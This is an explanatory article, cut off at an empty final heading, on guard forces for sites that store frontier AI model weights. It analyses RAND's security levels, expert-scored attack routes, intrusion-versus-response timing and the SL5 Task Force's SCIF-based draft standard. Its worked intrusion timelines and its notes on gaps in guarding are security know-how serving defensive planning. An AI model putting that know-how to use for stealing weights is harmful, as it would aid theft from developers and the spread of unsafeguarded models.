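# Guard forces proposed for sites that hold frontier AI model weights

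## Model weights, the sites that hold them and what guards do

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions or trillions of them, stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without the company that made it. This makes the weights of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) a plausible target for foreign intelligence services. Since about 2024, a small number of publications have addressed how to protect them.

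Much of that literature concerns computer security, but part of it concerns the guards at the buildings where the files are stored. Proposals range from the ordinary guards of a commercial data center, to vetted staff with a fast armed team on site, to protection by government forces or the military. Some people doubt that guards make much difference, since a spy can also get in through the network or an employee.

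### Why a stolen copy works at once

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American nonprofit research organization. The report focuses on weights because they are the end product of expensive computing power, training data and years of research, which a thief would not have to pay for. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

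A thief who has the weights still needs computing power to run the model and the architecture, which is the plan of how the weights connect. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, partly because it is much smaller, and added that a thief might be able to infer it from the weight files.

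A recent release gives an idea of the hardware needed to run a model. In October 2026 the French developer Mistral put the weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters online, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. (Parameters are the individual learned numbers, or weights.) All the examples in Mistral's documentation run the model on eight graphics processors, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Serving millions of customers would take far more, but a state that wants a model for its own hackers or weapons researchers doesn't need that capacity.

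*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares the theft of weights with the theft of research methods. A stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability" with no further research and development, while a stolen training method helps only someone who has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

The thief can also change the model. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of AI companies and security specialists. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that whoever steals the weights can remove the safety training that the developer added before release, and that the developer loses any say over who uses the model and for what.

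No one can undo a theft of model weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Recovering a stolen drive does not solve the problem the way recovering a stolen painting does, because police cannot know how many copies of the weights exist. Guards at a weight site therefore have to stop the theft while it is happening.

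### How large the files are

RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models take up terabytes of storage and would keep growing. Developers of the leading closed models mostly keep their parameter counts to themselves, so the firmest current figures come from models whose weights are public. One of the largest is Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The documentation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion parameters and a storage format that uses 4 bits for each weight. The arithmetic is short:

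- 2.8 trillion parameters × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits
- 11.2 trillion bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The actual files total 1.56 terabytes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The extra tenth or so comes from a shared scaling factor that the format adds for each small block of weights, and probably from parts of the model that use more than 4 bits per weight. File size depends heavily on precision. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would fill 5.6 terabytes and Mistral's smaller one would fill 2 terabytes.

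Kimi K3 needs no guards, since anyone may download it. It is only a rough stand-in for the closed models. It scores close to some of the leading American models on Moonshot AI's own tests, but a closed model with similar scores could well be several times larger.

RAND saw the size of the weights as a help to the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice and block. This seems right for transfers over a network. At a steady one gigabit per second, 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours to send, and a site can set its outgoing connection far slower than that. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the SL5 Task Force's draft requirements for sites meant to withstand the most capable states, relies on this by placing a physical limit on the bandwidth out of the area that holds the weights, so that the weights stay there even if other defenses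 fail. The size is less help to guards at the door, because a person can carry the weights out on a two-terabyte drive that fits in a pocket.

### Where the copies sit

A guard force protects a place, and the weights of a working model are usually in several places. RAND listed five settings in which a developer has to protect them:

- training, on a large cluster of chips in a data center;
- research on the finished model, such as further tuning;
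- internal use by the developer's own staff;
- the public service, which runs on inference sites (data centers that answer users' requests);
- installations on the premises of another organization, which runs the model itself.

Commercial use makes tight guarding harder. Customers expect the service to be available online at all hours, and a developer that serves them from several data centers needs a copy of the weights in each one. The guards at those data centers may work for someone other than the developer.

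Weights may also be kept in offices and on personal devices. Thiergart said in 2025 that developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected them to move the weights back into data centers. This was her own assessment from working with the companies, and the practice may have changed since. Guarding a data center heavily does little to protect the weights if an engineer also has a copy at home. RAND's catalog of attacks includes both searching for "additional (less secure) copies" and gaining physical access to devices in other locations.

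The SL5 draft standard reduces the number of places that hold the weights. Systems with direct access to the protected weights go into a "Weight Enclave", which must be within a single building and runs only approved code. A wider network surrounds the enclaves and has no connection to the outside world. Offices, for instance in San Francisco, can join this network over encrypted links, but every room with access to it must meet the same physical requirements as the data center. The draft calls these rooms Red Zones, and offices that contain them therefore need guarding too.

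### What guards do

The guards at a site, armed or unarmed, make up its protective force. Their most routine job is to control entry. They check identities, escort visitors and keep out phones and storage devices. Because model weights can fit on a device small enough to pocket, searching people as they leave matters as much as checking them when they arrive. Guards also detect intruders by patrolling and by watching cameras and alarm panels. Sensors produce many false alarms, so someone has to check whether each alarm is real. Guards respond to real alarms by stopping the intruder or causing enough delay for someone else to do so.

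Locks, walls and fences do not stop a determined intruder. They cost him time. The basic condition for stopping him is therefore a comparison of two times:

**delay after detection > response time**

The left side is the time the intruder still needs after the first alarm. The right side is the time from that alarm until people who can stop him arrive, including the time taken to check the alarm and call them.

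In a hypothetical theft, an intruder needs 1 minute to cross the fence, 3 to get through the outer door, 4 to get through the data hall door, 3 to pull the drives out of a rack and 4 to get away, or 15 minutes in total. An armed team on site can reach him 5 minutes after an alarm, and the police can reach him in 21. If a sensor detects him as he starts to cross the fence, only the on-site team can arrive before he escapes. If the first alarm comes when he gets through the data hall door, he needs 7 more minutes, so the team can still arrive in time. If nobody notices him until the drives are out of the rack, he needs only 4 more minutes, and neither the team nor the police can reach him before he escapes.

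Delay before the alarm therefore gives the responders no extra time. If a thick outer wall has no sensor, the intruder just spends longer getting through it undetected. The owner of a site can move detection outward, add obstacles behind the sensors or bring the responders closer, and each can partly substitute for the others. In the invented case, the police would be enough if the doors inside the fence held for a little over six minutes longer.

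Guards have until a complete copy of the weights leaves the building, whether someone carries it out or sends it over a network. At one gigabyte per second, a good speed for a portable drive, copying 1.56 terabytes takes 26 minutes. If the intruder in the example had to copy the files instead of taking the drives, he would need 38 minutes, and the police would arrive well before he finished. Taking the drives is faster, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the removal of devices and storage as a separate attack. If the drives are encrypted and the keys are stored elsewhere, the thief can't read what he takes. Encryption can therefore change how many guards a site needs.

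The three usual kinds of guard differ mainly in what they do to the right-hand side of the inequality.

Unarmed guards control entry and raise the alarm. They can deal with a trespasser or a thief who would rather run than fight. Against armed intruders they can do little more than call for help, so the response time is however long that help takes to arrive.

Armed guards on site can cut the response time to minutes. The inequality covers only their arrival. Whether they then defeat the attackers depends on how many guards there are and how their training and weapons compare with the attackers'.

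Police and troops can bring far more force than guards, but they have to travel unless they are stationed at the site. Their response time depends on the site's location, which its owner chooses early. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) call for security staff to take part in choosing a site before the company buys land or signs a lease, so that the site can meet physical security standards without excessive or costly compensating measures. Being an hour from the nearest police station, for example, would be expensive to compensate for.

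All of this presupposes an alarm. An employee with a valid badge who copies files at his own desk may never set one off.

### The scales of attackers and defenses

The strength a guard force needs depends on which attackers it must stop. RAND sorted attackers into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The table lists the upper limits on an attacker's resources for a single operation at each level, taken from the full definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

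| Level | Attacker (OC) | Resources for one operation | What a system at the matching SL should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 | Likely stops amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Likely stops syndicates or insiders |
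| 4 | Leading state-backed groups, standard operations | 100 people with varied skills, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Likely stops most such operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years of work, $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built over decades | Could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

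RAND defines each security level by the attackers it should stop. It also listed measures for each level, including guards, but offered the lists as estimates of the minimum and not as a standard to certify against. Levels 1 to 4 would "likely" stop their attackers, while level 5 (SL5) could only "plausibly" be said to do so. RAND wrote in a 2024 report that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A year later, Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the top operations of the most capable states.

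For guards, the important step on the scale is from OC3 to OC4. The definition of OC3 covers information security professionals and insiders. From OC4 upward, the attacker's team also includes specialists in physical operations and in recruiting human sources, and it has legal cover from a state. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* similarly argues that physical attack becomes more relevant once the adversary is a sophisticated state. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 operations number only a handful and are reserved for a government's highest priorities.

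The SL5 draft standard adopts the OC5 attacker almost word for word. It covers operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and it lists physical intrusion among the attacks to expect. RAND built the OC scale in consultation with some thirty experts from government, industry and the AI companies. They agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weak ones, and their views on physical break-ins varied widely, so the figures should not be read as measurements.

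The two documents also cover different threats. RAND's levels concern only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND left out attacks that damage a model or put it out of service, though it acknowledged that they matter. The SL5 draft is meant to protect the integrity and availability of the models as well as their secrecy, and Nevo's proposal also covers malicious modification and sabotage. A saboteur doesn't need to carry anything out, so in the invented break-in above he would be finished when he reached the rack, after 8 minutes instead of 15, and the armed team on site would have 3 minutes to spare instead of 10.

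## What RAND's five security levels ask of guards

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, lists security measures for each of five levels and calls each list a "benchmark". Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The main chapters give each measure a short label, and an appendix describes it more fully. The labels for guarding are vague, especially at SL5, where the label is "increased significant guarding". The appendix is more specific but has only a few sentences about guards. Most of the measures concern software, networks and staff.

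### From a cloud provider's guards to armed guards

At SL1, the developer keeps its weights mainly with ordinary cloud providers, whose data centers already have security guards, so it needs no guards of its own. RAND's wording is "primarily (but not necessarily exclusively)", so SL1 also allows an unguarded copy on a researcher's laptop.

At SL2, guards protect the data center, only authorized people get in, and the site restricts and logs visits. A standard cloud data center meets the guarding requirement, so a developer that already uses the cloud sees little change in the guards there when it moves from SL1 to SL2. But the developer can no longer keep weights on laptops or other local devices, and its offices need cameras, alarms and guards, who may work for the landlord.

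From SL3 on, every path from a public space to the machines must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints at all times. The building's owner is no longer allowed to run the data center's security, so the developer must do it or hire a high-end security firm. Someone must sweep the premises for intruders often (hourly, for example) and search the premises thoroughly for unauthorized devices (monthly, for example). The developer must also have testers try to get into the building.

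A locked door counts as much as a staffed checkpoint under the rule on paths, so a site could satisfy that rule without posting guards at any door. The sweeps for intruders do need people, but they give only modest protection against a fast thief, and more against someone who hides in the building and waits. An hourly sweep would coincide with the 15-minute visit in the invented break-in above about one time in four, and less often if the intruder knew the timetable.

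The searches for devices are meant to find equipment that an intruder has planted. Nevo and colleagues warn that encryption alone does not keep out an attacker with physical access to the machines, because he can plant something that records a key or copies data the next time a legitimate user logs in. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer costs $180. A search at the exit will not find the cable, because the intruder leaves it behind. If searches for devices are monthly, one planted on a random day stays in place for about two weeks on average before the next search.

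At SL4, people and digital systems guard every access route at all times, and they must prevent any one or two people from getting in without further approval. This is stricter than the common rule that two people must be present, since it would also stop two bribed employees working together. The site records every entry on paper and electronically, and nobody may bring a phone, laptop or storage device near the machines.

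At SL4, the developer partly chooses what the guards surround, because the "protected setup" that holds the weights can be a single machine or a whole data center. Ordinary rented space in a cloud provider's hall doesn't qualify, because the developer's hardware needs at least a room of its own. If the setup is that room, guards at the provider's front gate are not enough, and guards must also cover the routes to the room.

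SL5 is the first level that calls for weapons, with "multiple armed guards" and digital systems securing the protected areas at all times. Nobody may work with the system alone, even with full authorization, which amounts to a two-person integrity rule. Inspections for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables become weekly, which cuts the average time a planted device stays in place to three or four days.

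SL5 also limits what may leave the isolated network where the developer trains and studies the model. Several people must approve each removal, including those of paper documents, and the total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. At that rate, Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would take 31 months to remove. Such a limit works only if someone at the door checks that nothing unapproved leaves.

Some of the SL5 guards would work away from the site. Nevo and colleagues call for physical protection, such as security guards, for all senior officials of the developer and everyone with access to sensitive materials, to make them harder to threaten or extort. They do not specify how close the protection should be, which greatly affects the cost. The SL3 benchmark allows up to 50 people direct access to weights on an isolated network. Giving each of them one guard around the clock would take about 210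 full-time guards, far more than most sites would need at their doors, so a lighter arrangement seems more likely.

Finally, any system that holds the weights or has access to them needs protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, its most restricted intelligence. For some details, Nevo and colleagues refer to the technical specifications for the rooms where agencies keep such material, and they advise consulting government bodies for the rest. They say the site does not need government accreditation.

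### What RAND specifies and what it leaves open

The table sums up the guarding at the place where the weights are, as Nevo and colleagues describe it.

| Level | Guarding of the weights | At all times? | Armed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The cloud provider's guards | Not specified | Not specified |
| SL2 | Guards, with entry only for authorized people | Not specified | Not specified |
| SL3 | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path, with frequent sweeps | Yes, but locks can replace guards | Not specified |
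| SL4 | People and digital systems on every access route | Yes | Not specified |
| SL5 | Multiple guards and digital systems, with no one alone at the machines | Yes | Yes |

No level specifies a number of guards, though the wording implies a minimum in some cases. Staffing one post at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave or illness. "Multiple" armed guards means at least two on duty, so an SL5 site with a single protected area needs at least nine on the payroll. The benchmark gives no way to tell whether two guards on duty would be enough.

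No level sets a response time either. This is the largest gap in the guarding requirements, because responders can stop an intruder only if they arrive before he finishes. The benchmarks include barriers and people but don't specify how long the barriers should hold or who comes when the guards on duty call for help. An SL5 site with two armed guards and the nearest reinforcements an hour away would comply with the sentence on guarding. SL5 could require a response time only through its reference to the government's rules for intelligence facilities.

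Government guards do not appear at any level because RAND covered only measures that AI companies can take themselves. The report also has no separate entry on vetting guards. Background checks begin at SL3 and cover all of the developer's employees, which would include guards it employs directly. Guards from an outside firm would presumably fall under the rule for suppliers, which requires a supplier's security to match the developer's if the supplier's staff could get at sensitive material.

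RAND's security levels don't include a five-minute armed response, a minimum number of guards or soldiers at the gate, so it is a mistake to cite RAND for any of these. The mistake is easy to make because the SL5 Task Force's draft standard also uses the name "SL5", but the Red Zones in that draft come from the Task Force. The fast armed teams and government forces in other proposals also need their own justification.

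### How the measures were matched to attackers

RAND first compiled 38 ways of getting at model weights, seven of them physical. It included an attack if it could find a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public. The experts then estimated how likely each attack was to succeed for each of the five classes of attacker. The scores stand for ranges of probability:

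- 1 means up to 20 percent;
- 2 means 20 to 40 percent;
- 3 means 40 to 60 percent;
- 4 means 60 to 80 percent;
- 5 means more than 80 percent.

Measures against an attack then begin at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. Direct access to the machines, for example, scores 1 for amateurs (OC1) and opportunistic professionals (OC2), but 3 for crime syndicates and insiders (OC3). Measures against it should therefore begin at SL3, which is where the two locked doors and the sweeps first appear.

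Here are the scores that Nevo and colleagues report for armed attack, next to some of the other routes.

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with suppliers' services or equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
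| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bribing or persuading an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to the machines | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

By these scores, only states pose a threat of armed attack. Nine of the 38 attacks score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and more than 1 for some attacker above it (eight, according to the report's text). Four of the nine are physical: defeating electronic access controls, breaking into tamper-resistant hardware, armed break-in and military takeover. A developer worried only about criminals could skip the defenses against all of these.

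For a state's standard operations (OC4), an armed break-in has a 20 to 40 percent chance of success, while tricking the staff or using an unknown software flaw has a more than 80 percent chance. The gap narrows for top-priority operations (OC5). At both levels, a quiet physical attack on locks and cameras scores higher than an armed attack. If the scores are about right, a guard's ability to notice that a camera has stopped working is at least as valuable as the ability to win a gunfight. That conclusion also fits the SL4 rule that people and digital systems must guard each route together, since an attacker who hacks the cameras still has to get past a person.

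The rule for assigning measures explains the armed guards less well. Armed break-ins first score above 1 at OC4, so a strict reading of the rule would have SL4 sites arm their guards, but the report does not require this. Perhaps unarmed guards, alarms and doors were considered enough against most OC4 operations, but the report gives no reason. Military takeover first scores above 1 at OC5, so SL5 should include a defense against it. A few armed guards would not hold off a military unit, and nothing else on the SL5 list seems meant to.

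The mismatch also occurs in the opposite direction. Leaving an infected USB stick where an employee will find it scores 2 even for amateurs, but the first measure that mentions this attack by name, training staff never to plug in an untrusted device, appears at SL2. RAND acknowledged that it did not apply a strict formula. It also considered how measures interact and how many layers of defense a system needs, and revised the lists over several rounds with the experts, looking for compromises where they disagreed. The armed guards at SL5 are best understood as a result of that judgment, since the scores alone would have put them at a different level.

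### What the scores measure

RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker toward the weights, even if many steps remained. The table therefore doesn't rank how likely each route is to lose a company its weights. Tricking an engineer out of a password counts as a full success, though the thief may then face several more barriers. A successful armed break-in could end with the thief leaving with the drives. A score of 5 for stealing a password may therefore help a thief less than a 4 for an armed break-in.

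The scores also assume a weak target, an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. If an attack is aimed at a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts were to assume that the target has that defense. An OC5 attacker's score of 4 for an armed break-in thus appears to describe a raid on a building with ordinary guards. The table gives no score for the same raid on a building with armed guards, so a developer deciding whether to pay for them cannot use it to tell how much they would help.

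The score also depends on the attacker's willingness, because the experts were to estimate the chance that a weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that he would go ahead given the costs and risks. Nevo and colleagues wrote that seizing a facility is "not too difficult" for organizations that have trained people for harder targets. The enormous cost and likely retaliation hold a state back. The low score of 2 for a military takeover therefore mostly reflects deterrence, and very little of it reflects the site's physical security. Similar considerations lower the score for an armed break-in, where the attackers risk arrest and are easier to trace to their sponsor.

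Each score describes one attempt by one attacker, and repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success. If five independent attempts each have a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is 67 percent. This makes the cyber routes look still worse for the defender, because a state can send new deceptive emails every week but can hardly raid the same building five times.

Records of ordinary breaches also suggest that physical attacks are less common than other kinds. Nevo and colleagues cite a database of more than 20,000 US data breaches, almost 12 percent of which involved some physical element. The database may define "physical" differently from RAND, and it includes only breaches that somebody noticed and reported, so it is weak evidence of what a foreign intelligence service would do to get a frontier model.

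RAND still considered guards necessary. In its view, extra investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another, so a site with a perfectly secured network still needs guards. But better guarding is not among the eight urgent steps for developers in RAND's summary, which include cutting the number of people with access, running insider threat programs and hiring outside teams to simulate attacks. The closest is centralizing all copies of the weights on a small number of systems, which would leave fewer places to guard.

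### How much the experts agreed

RAND based the levels mainly on interviews (32 according to the methods chapter, 31 according to the conclusion). The interviewees were six government national security staff who specialize in information security, six experts from the information security industry, 14 senior people at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. RAND chose them mainly to answer questions about computers, and lists none as a specialist in guard forces or in protecting buildings. Some of the government staff may well have had such experience.

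Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, so some scores may rest on a few opinions. Some experts gave ranges or descriptions instead of numbers, and RAND chose what it called a "center of mass" rather than calculating an average, after setting aside claims that known cases contradicted. The published table leaves out the ranges. This matters little for software attacks, because the experts mostly agreed, but their answers on physical attacks varied widely, and a 4 could come from general agreement on 4 or from a mixture of 2s and 5s.

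RAND's experts also disagreed about what each level should contain. They broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed somewhat on the details of SL3, and were far apart on SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures are enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. Armed guards would be a waste of money if either view were right, because either two locked doors and regular sweeps would be enough or nothing would be. The case for the SL5 guards depends on the truth lying somewhere between these views, and RAND did not report how many of its experts thought it did.

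The experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to do a lot of harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. Armed guards at the perimeter would probably disrupt these less than banning phones or forbidding anyone to work alone with the system, because engineers pass the guards once in the morning but must follow the other two rules all day. The experts agreed much more about insiders, whom they generally saw as a significant source of risk that deserves a significant effort.

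RAND thought its assessments might underestimate the threat, partly because victims rarely disclose state attacks. National security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This seems a good reason to raise the scores for quiet entry, but a weaker reason to raise those for armed raids, which are much harder to keep secret.

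### Why SL5 was out of reach

Besides judging SL5 out of reach in 2024, RAND thought that putting all of its measures in place would likely take help from the national security community. Read beside a list that includes armed guards, this can sound like a call for government protection of the sites. The passages that mention outside help suggest something else. Nevo and colleagues send developers to government bodies for:

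- the full specifications for protecting Top Secret intelligence;
- guidance on tamperproof enclosures for the chips that hold the weights;
- software and hardware that the national security community has developed or recommends;
- counterintelligence support for staff.

In every case, the help consists of knowledge, vetted products or intelligence. A company could hire armed guards without any of it.

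The obstacle to SL5 was mostly technical. A model that serves the public has to be connected to the outside world, and RAND saw no way for standard products to defend that connection against a determined state. It proposed developing specialized hardware, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that would run and fine-tune a model but could never output the weights. Nevo and colleagues knew of no existing version. Such hardware would make the guards' job easier, because a thief who carried off the device would still have to defeat the enclosure before he could use the weights. That could give the authorities time to find him. The SL5 guarding requirements would still apply, though, because the enclosure is an additional defense.

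According to the report's summary, the measures needed against the most capable attackers could take about five years, or until about 2029. Progress since then has mainly been in written requirements. Nevo still saw no suitable facility in 2025. The 2026 draft SL5 standard sets physical requirements for the rooms around the weights that go well beyond RAND's few sentences on the subject.

The scores describe the situation in mid-2024. Nevo and colleagues marked seven attacks that they thought could change very rapidly, including social engineering, password cracking and all of the attacks specific to AI. None of the seven is a physical attack. Methods of physical break-in plausibly change slowly, but attackers' willingness to use them could change much faster. Nevo and colleagues noted that foreign military attacks might begin if particular models gained strategic importance. That would raise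 the score for a military takeover even if no army had become more capable.

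## The case for privately guarded sites built to intelligence standards

RAND's SL5 benchmark refers developers to the US government's rules for storing its most restricted intelligence, but gives few details of them. The SL5 Task Force bases its draft standard on those rules and argues that AI companies should start building to them now, before anyone knows whether this will be necessary.

The intelligence standards cover Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), which can be single rooms or whole buildings. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) governs how agencies and their contractors build, alarm and accredit them. Most of the detail is in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), a public document that specifies even the type of screw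 used in the walls. A company can build a copy of a SCIF without permission, but it may not keep classified material there.

### Why build before anyone needs SL5

Thiergart and colleagues don't expect companies to run at SL5 today. They want a developer to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to, and they want that option to exist by 2028 or 2029. (The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months. The institute is the nonprofit that houses the project.)

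These sites are meant mainly for a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. Such a developer would get more value from using its best model in-house than from selling access to it, so it would lose less than it would today by cutting the model off from the internet. Foreign states would also have more reason to steal the model. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive only after a developer has reached this stage.

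Six months is too short to put up a building, so the draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, including construction, hardware and an organization to run the site. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's specifications for SCIFs, an accrediting official should see the security plans before anyone designs the building, orders materials or signs contracts. US citizens should do the building work where possible, and guards may check identities and search vehicles at the construction site. A company that decides in 2028 to turn an ordinary data center into a SCIF can't take these steps retroactively.

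A retrofit may require extensive demolition. Under the rules for some SCIFs abroad, an agency that extends a SCIF into space it had not controlled at the Secret level must first demolish as much of that space as it can. The rule does not apply inside the US, but the risk that someone has already hidden a device in the walls exists there too.

The government's own timetable is also slow. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence gave all SCIFs in the US almost four years, until the end of 2028, to meet ICD 705, a directive that dates from 2010 (Security Industry Association, 2026). But this deadline is a weak guide to how fast a rich company could build, partly because many of those SCIFs presumably have to stay open during the work.

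Companies are already building the data centers that will be in service in 2028. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, says US operators raised their spending on physical assets by 40 percent from 2022 to 2024 and judges that these sites are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. Nevo and colleagues argued in 2024 that if AI improved quickly, adequate security would require investments "starting today". Nevo's later plan for a government-led program also aims to keep adequate security possible.

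The argument is much stronger for some parts of a site than for others. Nobody can move a finished data center away from a public road. Cooling is another problem, because a hall full of AI chips needs a lot of it, and the SCIF rules call for steel bars or grilles in most openings larger than 96 square inches (about 10 inches by 10). Adding bars and radio shielding to a working hall could mean shutting down the chips for weeks. But a company could hire and train guards in far less time than it takes to build a data center, although vetting them might slow this down. For the guard force, the company mostly needs to decide early how far out to put the fence and where the response team will wait.

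### The rooms around the weights

In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest a perimeter fence, access controls on the building and controlled areas around each Red Zone, so that someone is likely to notice an intruder before he reaches the zone. They call this layering security in depth, a term from the SCIF rules, and want it to influence the choice of site.

Black Zones are areas with no network path to protected information. They can be in the same building as a Red Zone, which saves the developer from hardening the whole building. But people without clearance may then work on the other side of a wall from the Red Zone, and the guards have to watch a boundary inside the building as well as the one outside.

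A Red Zone is an enclosure with no gaps in its walls, floor or ceiling. It has no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding blocks the radio signals that computers give off, which a spy could otherwise pick up from outside. Every way in or out is a mantrap, a small space between two doors that never open at the same time, with sensors to detect anyone who follows an authorized person through.

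Only staff cleared to SenL-5, the top tier of the Task Force's private clearance scheme, may enter without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including outside repair technicians and staff one tier down, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the site logs what they do.

These measures protect well against quiet entry, which RAND's experts scored as more likely to succeed than an armed raid. They protect much less against force, because SCIFs are built for other purposes. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lists these as preventing signal leaks, preventing accidental observation by or disclosure to unauthorized people, and detecting unauthorized entry. The suggested standard wall for a SCIF is three layers of plasterboard on studs. Stronger versions add steel mesh or half-inch plywood, and the rules for SCIFs abroad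 rate these walls as resisting forced entry for five minutes. A developer could instead build the vault described in the specifications, which has eight inches of reinforced concrete, but the SL5 draft doesn't require it.

The draft also does not specify which parts of ICD 705 apply. That depends on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and keys, or sabotage and the theft of research methods as well. Soundproofing, for instance, matters in an office where people discuss secrets but hardly at all in a server hall full of fans. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether the weights need their own building, room or just a rack. With a separate rack, people who don't need access to the weights could walk past them every day, and guards at the door could do little about it.

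The Foundation for American Innovation also supported adapting existing rules, and recommended starting from a proven baseline until someone writes a standard for AI data centers. It found that, outside classified sites, current standards rarely require enough protection against leaking signals. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose catalog of controls the SL5 draft builds on, has since published its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026).

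The SL5 draft is still at version 0.1. The SL5 Task Force updated it in June 2026 but did not change the March rules on zones, walls and alarms in its *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*.

### Five minutes or fifteen

Unlike RAND's benchmarks, the draft sets response times. Responders have 5 minutes to answer an alarm if the material is in "open storage", meaning it is accessible outside a safe. They have 15 minutes for "closed storage", where staff lock the material in government-approved containers whenever the room is empty.

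The draft cites the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's SCIF specifications. For open storage inside the US, these require the 5-minute response only at sites without security in depth and allow 15 minutes at sites that have it. The draft requires security in depth everywhere but omits this exception, so read literally it is stricter than the rules for intelligence agencies. A developer that preferred 15 minutes could still cite the specifications and claim to be following the draft's source.

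Neither document assigns AI clusters to a category, so this paragraph is inference. A running cluster most resembles open storage, because its weights are in memory and on drives in the racks day and night and can't be locked in a safe after hours. It also resembles a "continuous operation" SCIF, for which the overseas rules set a 5-minute response time. The specifications give some reason to doubt that encrypted drives and tamper-resistant chips could replace a safe, since they don't allow untested equipment to substitute for certain tested items, such as approved combination locks. A backup drive in an approved safe would be a clearer case of closed storage.

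The specifications are vague about who responds to alarms. An alarm counts as a break-in until someone resolves it. The "response force" secures the SCIF, as far as a written support agreement permits, until a person with the right clearance arrives to inspect the inside and reset the alarm. The agreement suggests that the responders can come from an outside organization. The cleared person has 60 minutes unless the accrediting official sets another limit. The specifications don't require the responders to carry weapons or set a minimum number of them.

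This arrangement works well for a false alarm or a burglar who has already left, but less well if an intruder is still inside. The draft's physical controls make no emergency exception to the escort rule, so a guard without SenL-5 could not follow an intruder into a Red Zone without an escort. He could wait at the exit, which would stop someone carrying out drives but not someone wrecking the machines. The developer could vet the whole response team to SenL-5 or write an exception. The exception would cost less, but an attacker who had bribed a guard could then set off an alarm to get that guard into the Red Zone.

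Staff also have to know that something is wrong. SCIF alarms go into armed mode when the last person leaves, and most of the sensors may be off while people are at work. If the two-person rule keeps two people in the Red Zone around the clock, the site relies mainly on them to raise the alarm. The overseas rules require a duress alarm for continuously staffed SCIFs in the most dangerous places, and a Red Zone would need one too.

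### What ten minutes are worth

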